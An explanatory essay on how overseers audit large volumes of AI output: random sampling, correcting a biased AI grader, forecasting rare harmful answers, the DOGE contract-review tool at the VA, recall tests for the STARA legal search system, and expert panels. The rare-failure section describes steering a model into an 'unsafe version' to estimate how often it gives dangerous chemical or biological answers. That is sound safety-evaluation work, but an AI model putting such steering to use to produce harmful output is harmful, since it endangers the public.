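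The auditors could instead review five provisions in each of 80 chapters. The design effect would then be 1.8, and the 400 reviews would be worth about 222. This takes more preparation per provision, and experts would be less likely to notice conflicting provisions than if they read all 20 in a chapter. Spreading the reviews widely is usually better for estimating an error rate, but auditors who mainly want to understand how the model goes wrong may prefer fewer, longer readings.

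### Correcting an automatic grader

A second AI model could grade all 100,000 judgments for far less than the experts would charge for a few hundred. The grader makes mistakes too, so its pass rate alone isn't reliable. In prediction-powered inference, the grader checks every judgment, the experts check a random sample, and the auditors use that sample to measure the grader's bias and correct the pass rate for it.

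Suppose the grader passes 96% of the 100,000 judgments. On the 400 that the experts also review, the grader passes 97% and the experts pass 91%. The grader's pass rate on this sample is therefore 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the judgments is 96% − 6% = 90%. This correction raises the estimated number of errors in the code from 4,000 to 10,000.

The same calculation can also start from the experts' estimate of 91%. The grader passed slightly more of the 400 than of the whole code, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little easier than the rest, so the estimate comes down by one percentage point.

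In symbols, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate as

*θ* = *p* − (1/*m*) Σ(*Ŷ* − *Y*),

where *p* is the grader's pass rate on everything, *m* is now the number of items the experts reviewed, and *Ŷ* and *Y* are the grader's and the experts' verdicts on each of those items (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The estimate is unbiased for any sample size, however bad the grader is, provided the experts' items are a random sample of the same material. If the experts reviewed only tax law, the correction would hold only for tax law.

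A bad grader still makes the estimate less precise. When the grader has checked a very large number of items, almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 that the experts also checked, and it grows as the grader and the experts disagree more often. In the best case, the grader wrongly passed 24 of the 400 judgments and made no other mistakes. The margin of error is then ±2.3 points, compared with ±2.8 for the experts alone. But the pass rates would be the same if the grader had wrongly passed 30 judgments and wrongly failed six. The margin would then be ±2.9, slightly worse than if the auditors had ignored the grader. More recent versions of the method reduce this risk by giving an unhelpful grader less weight.

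In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated what happens when researchers skip the correction. Many studies show that an AI grader agrees well with people on a small sample, then run statistical tests on the grader's scores as if people had given them. In the simulations, this produced too many false positives, meaning apparent differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

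That result seems odd, but the legal example suggests how good agreement can mislead. In the best case above, the grader and the experts agreed on 94% of the 400 judgments, but the grader's mistakes all went in the same direction, so it missed more than half of the errors. A standard confidence interval based on its 100,000 verdicts would be 96% ± 0.1 points, which is very narrow but does not contain the true value. More grading by the same model would narrow the interval further without correcting the error.

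Arawjo also gives a realistic demonstration in which imaginary researchers combine several AI graders, set aside data for validation and have two people score a random subset. Their grader reaches "substantial agreement" with the human raters, but they still get a false result that looks highly significant. Arawjo's software applies the correction automatically and does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

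As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using the correction when the squared correlation between the grader's scores and people's scores is at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. Even in its best case, the grader in the legal example would reach only about 0.3. At 0.4, a well-weighted correction would make 400 expert reviews as informative as about 670, which is a useful saving but still requires experts.

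A grader's bias can also change when someone edits its instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested an AI grader that decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in the grader's instructions. When most examples were "yes", the grader's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on one set of questions and 19.5 points higher on another. An equal skew toward "no" had no such effect.

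Balancing the examples removed the inflation, although the grader's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable. The study tested only one grader on answers from one model, so other graders may behave differently. Still, auditors should probably measure the bias again whenever they change a grader's instructions, since a 6-point correction could be far too small for the new instructions.

### What a sample leaves out

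A random sample is poor at finding rare errors. By the rule of three, if a defect occurs in one item per 100,000, it takes about 300,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, the legal code's 100,000 provisions would include one bad one. Even if they never drew the same provision twice, the auditors would have to review 95,000 provisions for a 95% chance of finding it, and their sample of 400 gives them a 0.4% chance.

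A random sample also misses most relational errors, because an expert can notice that two items conflict only if the sample contains both. A 1% sample has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any given item, so it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any given pair. If the model has overlooked conflicts between 1,000 pairs of provisions in the code, a 1% sample of 1,000 provisions would contain, on average, 0.1 of those pairs. Even if the sample did contain one, an expert would have to compare those two provisions to notice the conflict, and the sample has almost 500,000 pairs.

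Auditors can partly solve this problem by sampling pairs instead of single items. The US Code's 112,100 cross-references already list connected provisions, and experts could review 400 of them to estimate how often the model misreads an explicit connection.

The experts' mistakes are another problem, because the calculation assumes their verdicts are correct. If they overlook a third of the errors, they will find 36 when there are really 54, and report 9% when the true rate in the sample is 13.5%. The confidence interval doesn't account for these missed errors, and a larger sample doesn't help. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem, since it uses the experts' verdicts to correct the grader.

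Such mistakes are likely when the item doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. San Francisco's chapter on its redevelopment agency reads like a description of an existing body, so an expert who reviewed only that chapter could easily have agreed with a model that listed the agency. Auditors can reduce the problem by giving experts the definitions, cross-references and recent court rulings along with each item, but this slows every review, and somebody has to know which rulings are relevant.

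Finally, auditors who want to know about missed crimes also have to sample the provisions that the model rejected.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how often a model will fail in ways too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer in one test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small set, look at how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and extend the trend to larger sets.

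Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so making the set ten times larger moves the logarithm a third of the way to zero. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase moves it a third of the remaining way, which gives −3.1 for 10,000 queries and −2.0 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about 13% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the set.

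The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

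The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Future queries must come from the same source as the test queries, so the method doesn't account for users who change their behavior or attackers who learn from failed attempts. The trend among the ten riskiest test queries must also hold for larger numbers of queries, and an unlucky test set can distort that trend. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the method to work beyond that, but a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive to verify.

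Another group of methods makes the rare failure more common before counting it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample from the unsafe version and then reweight each answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

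*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of reweighting but targets much rarer failures. If more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen often. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They regularly shift their effort toward partly written answers that seem likely, based on the model's internal activity, to end in a failure.

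These methods would be only partly useful for a legal code. They need an automatic way to recognize a failure, such as a keyword that appears only in harmful answers. For a legal code, experts could decide the right answer for each sampled provision, and a computer could compare it with the model's answers over thousands of runs. That would reveal provisions the model occasionally gets wrong by chance. But a model that misunderstands a rare type of provision may get it wrong every time and show no sign of trouble on other provisions. If the sample contains no provision of that type, the methods would have no trend to extrapolate from.

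### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Many large errors are common enough for a small audit to find. In June 2025 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of the AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, finished the first version on his second day at work. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000.

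The program used an older OpenAI model to extract details such as the contract number and total value from the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. In a second pass, the model judged from the same text whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The instructions were to spare direct patient care, but they barely explained what the VA's hospitals need in order to provide it. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

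ProPublica went through the instructions with experts and found several kinds of mistake. Besides valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, the model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could easily do the work themselves. In one case, it extracted no details from a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, but still labeled the contract munchable on the assumption that the work was administrative. The lifts were described in the contract as critical safety devices. When DOGE staff revised the instructions in response to errors, they addressed only cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts.

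Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. He said that VA staff had later corrected the inaccurate values, and that no contract had ended without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". In a later statement to ProPublica, he said that employees at several levels, including the experts responsible for the contracts, reviewed each decision, and that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

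Checking a very small random sample would have exposed the wrong values. If the 1,100 contracts were among the 2,000 or so that the model flagged, they made up about half the list, and a random sample of ten would have included at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Even if they were scattered among all 76,000 contracts, a sample of about 200 would have had a 95% chance of including one. The reviewers wouldn't have needed any expertise, since a public database lists what the government's contracts are worth. They might not even have needed a sample, because anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen $34 million over a thousand times.

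Auditing the cancellation judgments would have taken more effort, but probably not much more. A hospital manager with the full text of 50 flagged contracts could have noticed cases like the ceiling lifts within a few days. The manager would have needed the full text because a reviewer who saw only the 2,500 words given to the model might well have made the same mistakes.

Somebody still had to review all 2,000 contracts to decide which to keep. At two hours each, this would have taken 4,000 hours, which a department with nearly 500,000 employees had enough staff to do. Officials say they reviewed the list, but it is unclear how carefully.

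The VA's inspector general has since examined the wider campaign to cancel contracts, which began before Lavingia arrived. The department ended 435 of the 2,210 contracts and orders under review, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the terminations generally complied with the rules. But on one day in February 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contracts and orders and get the results approved, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). This was almost a month before Lavingia wrote the tool, so it doesn't show how staff treated the tool's output, though it does show that "human review" can mean very little time per item.

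The department's reports to Congress also contained large errors. It initially valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion, but the inspector general put the figure at $1.1 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated values to a faulty tracking dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terms. An audit of the AI tool alone would therefore have missed these errors.

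One contract accounted for more than a third of the original total. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the department listed it at $44.8 billion, but its value in the federal database was about $85 million. A simple random sample of contracts could easily have missed it. Financial auditors often sample dollars instead, so a contract's chance of selection rises with its stated value. Ten such draws from the list would have had a 99% chance of picking this contract.

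## Finding what the model missed

Careful reviewers of the VA's list could remove contracts that didn't belong on it, but they couldn't find the wasteful contracts the model missed, because those weren't on the list.

In 2025, Surani and colleagues asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find every statute that defines a federal crime. In its best run it listed 84 provisions. As many as 88% were genuine, but they made up only 4.4% of the criminal provisions that earlier researchers had found. A lawyer who checked all 84 would have found about ten mistakes and no sign that some 1,400 known provisions were missing.

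The 88% is the tool's precision, the share of the provisions it reported that create crimes. The 4.4% is an estimate of its recall, the share of all crime-creating provisions that it reported. Experts can measure precision by checking a sample of the output. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many crimes the code contains, which is why people want the list. A model can also gain recall by giving up precision. A model that reported every provision in the code would have 100% recall, but its list would be useless.

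Overseers can still estimate recall. They can check how much of an earlier list the model found, sample the items it rejected, or compare two separate searches to estimate how many items both missed.

### How STARA searches a legal code

Before AI, researchers usually compiled such lists with keywords. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords and produced an "extensive, but not exhaustive" list, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). A keyword search misses any provision that expresses the same idea in other words.

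STARA uses keywords only to narrow the search, and a language model reads what is left. The system first splits the code into its smallest numbered parts, which can be eight levels deep, and then regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. In experiments, passages under 100 words often gave the model too little context, and passages over 2,000 words were too complex for it.

Even a passage of the right length may make no sense alone. One paragraph in Title 22 is a sentence fragment about cost savings from transferring agencies and staff to "the Corporation". The start of the sentence, several lines earlier, requires the President to send Congress a reorganization plan, and a separate definition identifies the Corporation as a federal development finance agency. STARA attaches the headings, the relevant definitions, the start of the sentence and any later text that modifies it. With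 this context, the fragment is clearly part of a required report.

The user describes what to look for, and a model turns the description into detailed criteria. The keyword filter picks out several thousand passages. The language model decides whether each one meets the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts details such as the penalty. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the passages it read. But it still wouldn't read the passages the filter dropped. Users can switch off the filter if they are willing to pay for the model to read the whole code.

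On federal crimes, the added context raised precision from 58% in a basic version without it to 98% in the full system. But the basic version found 99% of the known crimes, so anyone who measured only recall would have thought it was almost as good as the full system. The researchers suspect that it is easy to spot text that looks like a criminal offense, and much harder to tell a crime from a civil penalty.

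### Testing STARA against existing lists

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three searches for which people had already compiled lists.

| Search | Known | New | Precision | Recall on known items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The reference list for crimes came from the Heritage Foundation's computer count. The researchers removed provisions that Congress had since repealed or moved, then checked how many of the rest STARA had found. They also read each apparent miss, in case the list was wrong, and found that STARA had missed only about three provisions.

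STARA reported 1,983 criminal provisions in the U.S. Code. This is far fewer than the Heritage Foundation's count of 5,199 crimes because each provision is a section of the Code, which can contain several crimes. Recall was also measured by section, so a section that created three crimes counted as a success even if STARA identified only one of them.

The choice of unit matters even more for reports to Congress. STARA found almost five times as many sections as the House Clerk's list had (6,814 versus 1,449), but only about twice as many reports (more than 11,000 versus 5,778).

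The old lists couldn't be used to measure precision, because every correct result missing from them would have counted as a mistake. The researchers instead checked 50 random results from each search. For crimes, 49 of the 50 were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 89% to 99.9%. STARA's list of crimes could therefore contain between one and about 210 false entries.

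The precision for the 514 newly discovered provisions is even less certain. They make up about a quarter of the list, so a random sample of 50 would include around 13 of them. If the one mistake was among those 13, their precision would be about 92%, with an interval that reaches down to 64%. A legislator who wanted to know how many of the 514 were real would need a separate sample of them.

The extracted details were also less reliable than the list. In another sample of 50 provisions, STARA gave the prohibited conduct, severity and penalty completely and correctly for only 76%. The House bill on counting crimes calls for penalties as well as offenses, so this figure would matter a good deal to the Justice Department.

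The researchers later found that they hadn't merged duplicates properly in an earlier version of their paper, and they corrected the number of criminal provisions from 2,305 to 1,983. Precision and recall didn't change. A reviewer who judges entries one at a time would approve both copies of a duplicate, since each describes a real crime.

The researchers also measured human recall in San Francisco. Two city employees looked for commissions in parts of the city's codes that contained relevant keywords. In about two hours, one found 21 of the 35 known commissions in the Administrative Code (60%) and the other found 30 (86%). STARA searched all the codes and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, for 86 cents of computing.

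Its perfect recall applied only to commissions defined in the text it searched. The city's Commission Streamlining Task Force (2026) later listed 193 public bodies, of which 152 fell within its remit. Six of the 152 had their legal basis outside the city's Charter and codes. For example, the Joint Zoo Committee exists under a management agreement with the San Francisco Zoological Society, so a more careful search of the codes would not have found it. The task force also surveyed 42 city departments and found that 37 of the bodies were inactive, which the codes don't show either.

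### What San Francisco did with the results

STARA's list of commissions informed the task force, which recommended removing 60 bodies from the city's laws. The City Attorney's Office also used STARA to look for reports that city departments had to write. It found 528 and asked the departments which ones still served a purpose. In June 2025, it proposed deleting or consolidating 174 reports, or 36% of those that could be amended, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The 174 included quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency and a report on newspaper racks due every two years.

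The Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance in July 2026 by seven votes to four (Mission Local, 2026). Several supervisors and the board's clerk had complained that it was too broad for them to understand all the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand it. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the city would audit its surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Late amendments restored some reports, including ones on domestic violence and sexual harassment.

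Higher precision or recall would not have settled these objections, because the supervisors agreed that the law required the reports but disagreed about which ones the city should keep. Melgar supported the substance of the changes but thought that getting rid of reports was a policy decision that needed a better process.

### Sampling what the model rejected

Many corpora have no earlier list to compare the model's output with. Auditors can instead take a random sample of the items the model rejected and count how many it should have reported. Lawyers call this an elusion test. They use it in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, and software does much of the sorting. Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those the software rejected.

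Suppose a model reads a legal code of 100,000 provisions and reports 2,000 of them as crimes. Experts estimate that 98% of these, or 1,960, are genuine. They then read a random 2,399 of the 98,000 rejected provisions and find 12 crimes. The elusion rate is 0.5%, so the model has missed about 490 crimes, and its recall is

1,960 / (1,960 + 490) = 80%.

Even an elusion rate of 0.5% means here that the model missed a fifth of the crimes. The estimate is rough because the sample turned up only 12 missed crimes. The 95% interval runs from about 250 missed crimes to 860, which puts recall between 70% and 89%. At half an hour per provision, the sample would take 1,200 hours to review, six times the legislature's budget for the sampling audit.

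The sample size of 2,399 comes from legal practice. It estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on it among lawyers. It became part of a rule for when to stop reviewing documents. But two percent of 98,000 provisions is 1,960, as many crimes as the model found. An audit guaranteed only to be within this margin could report an elusion rate of zero when recall was 50%.

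*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for choosing a sample size by its margin of error, which suggests that they know recall to within the same margin. In the example, the margin for elusion is much smaller than two points because crimes are rare among the rejected provisions, but the interval for recall is still 19 points wide.

An elusion sample used alone can also overestimate recall, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. If only 1,000 of the 2,000 reported provisions were genuine, recall would be 67%, but auditors who assumed all 2,000 were genuine would still calculate 80%. Reviewers may also be biased if they know that the model has already rejected every document they see. Auditors can address both problems by mixing accepted and rejected items in one sample and hiding the model's answers. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted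 Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared such a combined sample with the elusion-only method on 169,000 documents from a real review.

For a system like STARA, auditors should take separate samples of the passages that the keyword filter dropped and the passages that the model read and rejected. If they find crimes in the first sample, they should broaden the filter, and if they find crimes in the second, they should clarify the criteria or use a better model. Crimes are probably more common in passages with suspicious keywords, so auditors could sample those more heavily and weight the results as before.

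Courts already expect some testing of this kind. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes a case in which LinkedIn used generative AI to review documents. The court held the AI to the same standard of reasonableness as older software. According to the article, LinkedIn could defend its review because of the process around the tool, including sampling and validation.

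### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see how many have marks. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, it probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. This is capture–recapture, and the same reasoning applies to two searches of a corpus. If the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, and *m* items appear in both, the estimated total is

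*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one lawyer finds 1,000 crimes in a legal code, another finds 900, and 600 are on both lists. The estimated total is 1,000 × 900 / 600 = 1,500. Together the lawyers have found 1,300 different crimes, so about 200 remain unfound.

Surani and colleagues didn't make this calculation for federal crimes, but their figures allow it. The Heritage Foundation's list has 1,469 sections and STARA's has 1,983. A recall of 99.8% implies that about 1,466 sections are on both lists, so the estimated total is 1,469 × 1,983 / 1,466, or about 1,987. The two lists together already contain 1,986, which would leave about one criminal section undiscovered. Allowing for false entries on STARA's list lowers the estimated total by about 40, but still leaves about one section to find.

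There is good reason to doubt that result, which would complete a search the Justice Department could not. The formula works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that a crime missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. The Heritage Foundation looked for phrases common in criminal statutes, such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also used a keyword filter. Surani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two searches may therefore have missed some of the same provisions.

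Suppose a code has 2,000 criminal sections, of which 1,500 use standard wording and 500 use unusual wording. Two searches each find 95% of the standard ones but only 5% of the unusual ones. Each finds 1,450 sections, and about 1,355 appear in both. The formula estimates a total of 1,552, which suggests the searches have found nearly everything, but they have missed about 455 sections. The lists overlap so much because both searches are good at finding the same easy cases.

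STARA's filter was broader than the Heritage Foundation's phrases, since it led to 514 more sections. But a crime whose wording matched neither set of keywords would be missing from both lists, and no calculation based on those lists could count it. The formula can also greatly overestimate the total. If one lawyer concentrates on tax law and the other on environmental law, for example, the estimate will be far too high because their lists will hardly overlap.

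Chao's estimator allows for some items being harder to find than others. It uses several searches and counts the items that turned up exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂). The estimated number that never turned up is *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). For example, if 200 crimes turned up once and 100 turned up twice, the estimate is that about 200 are still missing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) used this approach to decide when lawyers could stop reviewing documents, and it worked well in simulations. The estimator would not correct the count of crimes, however, because running STARA five times with the same filter would reveal nothing about the passages that the filter drops every time.

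A better remedy is to make one of the searches random. If the US Code has about 2,000 criminal sections among its roughly 60,000, experts who read 1,000 randomly chosen sections in full should find about 33. If STARA had reported 30 of those, its estimated recall would be about 91%, with an interval of 76% to 98%. That estimate is far less impressive than 99.8%, but it would account for crimes with unusual wording, as long as the experts recognized them.

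### When the reference list is wrong

People who compile reference lists also make mistakes, so a model checked against a list may be marked wrong when it is right. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months producing 200 pages of tables that compare the states' unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned these tables into a test called LaborBench. Some tables list only the states that have a certain kind of provision, so the researchers recorded "yes" for those states and "no" for the others. If the lawyers had overlooked a state's provision, the correct answer for that state was recorded as "no".

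A later study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested STARA and two commercial legal research tools on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions. The table also shows the best general-purpose model from the original study, which answered from passages a search engine had selected.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
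| General-purpose model with search | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI answered "yes" too often, and its 300-character limit on questions forced the researchers to cut most of the background. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions, but its accuracy on a set of 24 questions rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Eight of the 12 answers that changed went from "no" to "yes". Asking again in smaller batches may therefore be an easy way to find some omissions.

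STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that were wrong according to the answer key. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 were right and the government's lawyers had missed the provisions. Many concerned whether a state can waive repayment of overpaid benefits. The tables listed only financial hardship as a ground in California, although the statute also covers some overpayments that an employer induced. States word such rules differently, and some put them in definitions or cross-references, so they are easy to miss even after months of work.

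Most of the other 46 answers were reasoning errors, though some depended on how one reads the question. For example, STARA reported a method of calculating benefits that is still in Michigan's code but applies only to claims for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question didn't say whether expired rules counted.

STARA also gave 69 "no" answers where the key had "yes". Two questions accounted for 24 of them, and the researchers mainly blame the keyword filter, which dropped provisions with unusual wording. In some other cases the rule was in a regulation or an official interpretation. The Labor Department's lawyers had consulted those sources, but STARA had searched only statutes.

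STARA's corrected score of 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%. Its original 83% is a fairer comparison. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, rechecked all of its apparent errors but only a small part of the other tools' errors, because Westlaw AI alone had 596 false positives. With a corrected key, the commercial tools would gain credit for provisions they had found and the lawyers had missed, but lose credit for provisions that both had missed.

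Even for STARA, 92% is probably too high. Afane and colleagues rechecked only the answers on which STARA and the lawyers disagreed, so the corrections could turn an apparent error into a success but never the reverse. If both missed a provision, the test counted STARA's "no" as correct. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically recheck such cases.

STARA agreed with the original key on about 1,370 questions. If 3% of those shared answers were wrong, its true accuracy would be just under 90%. The study had already reviewed 250 disagreements, so checking a random 100 of the shared answers would have added fairly little work. If all 100 had been right, the rule of three would have put the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate among shared answers at about 3%.

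## Dividing the work among specialists

The Labor Department's lawyers missed at least 135 provisions, so even careful experts can be an unreliable standard for judging a model. Overseers can use more experts in three ways. Several experts can judge the same item and catch each other's mistakes. Each expert can judge only the items in their own field, so that together they cover more of the corpus. Or the experts can agree on a rule for accepting the model's outputs and have a computer apply it to every item.

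### Several experts on one item

Suppose five lawyers each judge whether a provision creates a crime, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five lawyers are right. A majority vote is therefore wrong less than a third as often as one lawyer.

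The votes also help locate the remaining mistakes. The lawyers split three to two on about 26% of provisions, and on those the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one lawyer. Nearly 90% of the panel's mistakes are in these close votes, so they are worth a second look. A unanimous verdict is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases.

Real lawyers learn from the same textbooks and read the same commentaries. Suppose that half the time all five share one opinion, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94% = 87% of the time, and adding more lawyers could not raise this above 90%. Unanimous verdicts are now wrong about 15% of the time and account for more than three-quarters of the mistakes, so rechecking only the close votes would miss most of them. The same applies to panels of AI models.

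Voting reduces accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each lawyer has a 40% chance of being right about a misleading text, such as San Francisco's chapter on its defunct redevelopment agency, the majority has a 32% chance of being right.

Panels also cover fewer provisions with the same number of reviews. If five lawyers review each provision, the legislature's 400 reviews cover only 80 provisions, and the margin of error around a 9% error rate grows from 2.8 to 6.3 percentage points.

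Genetics offers some evidence of how often experts disagree. ClinVar, a public archive run by the NCBI, collects judgments from laboratories and other experts on whether genetic variants cause disease. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* counted 10,810 ClinVar variants in three cholesterol genes in December 2025. Submitters had given conflicting classifications for 1,236 of them, or 11%. The rate was 7% in the gene *LDLR* and 17% in *APOB*.

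These rates probably understate disagreement, because a variant with only one submission can't have a conflict. But some conflicts are mild, such as when one laboratory calls a variant harmful and another calls it uncertain.

ClinVar rates each classification with gold stars. As *PRESCOTT* explains, one star means that a single submitter gave a classification with evidence, two mean that at least two laboratories agree, and three mean that an expert panel has reviewed the variant. A second star adds little if the laboratories relied on the same paper or software.

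### When a specialist can only say "not mine"

A vote requires several people who each understand the whole item. Yin and colleagues study questions that nobody can answer alone but specialists can narrow down. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. This judgment is called a complementary label, meaning a label that rules out one answer without giving the right one.

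In Yin and colleagues' protocol, each question has *K* possible answers, with one specialist responsible for each. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules that answer out. The overseer then measures *q*, the share of the time that the model avoids the answers specialists have ruled out.

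The model's accuracy is lower than *q*, because a wrong answer can also avoid the one that the specialist ruled out. The ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, so a wrong answer matches it with a probability of 1/(*K* − 1). A right answer never does. The accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The model chose a ruled-out answer 10% of the time, and only a third of its wrong answers would be ruled out, so 30% of its answers were wrong.

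A complementary label carries less information than a right answer, so the overseer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many for an equally precise estimate, where *K* is the number of answer options and *A* is the model's accuracy. For a model that is 80% accurate, this is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten. Replacing 400 right answers would therefore take 1,400 or 4,400 complementary labels. That may be worthwhile if a specialist can rule out an answer in a minute, and it may be the only choice if nobody can supply the right answers.

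An overseer who wants to grade only one model can skip the formula and send each of the model's answers to the specialist in the field that answer names, asking whether it is right. One question per item is enough if the specialist can reliably say yes or no. But specialists picked at random don't know what the model answered, and the overseer can reuse their labels to grade other models.

### Medical, financial and training experiments

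Yin and colleagues created the complementary labels from tests with known answers, so no real specialist ruled out any options. On a test with ten options per question, accuracy measured with the full answer key was 78.0%. The estimate from 300 labels giving the correct answer was 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The estimate from 300 complementary labels was 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points.

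In the medical experiment, a model sorted research paper abstracts by type of disease. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% with ordinary labels and 68.8% with complementary labels. An average of the two that gave more weight to the more precise estimate was 69.7% and had the smallest standard deviation.

The financial experiment went less well. A model sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. On the original 496 reports, ordinary labels gave an accuracy of 19.4%. Complementary labels gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, which made that estimate practically useless. On a larger set of 3,269 reports, the two estimates were 21.7% and 26.6%, and their weighted average was 22.6%. With 16 options and an accuracy of about 22%, the formula requires about 65 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones, but the experiment used 15 times as many.

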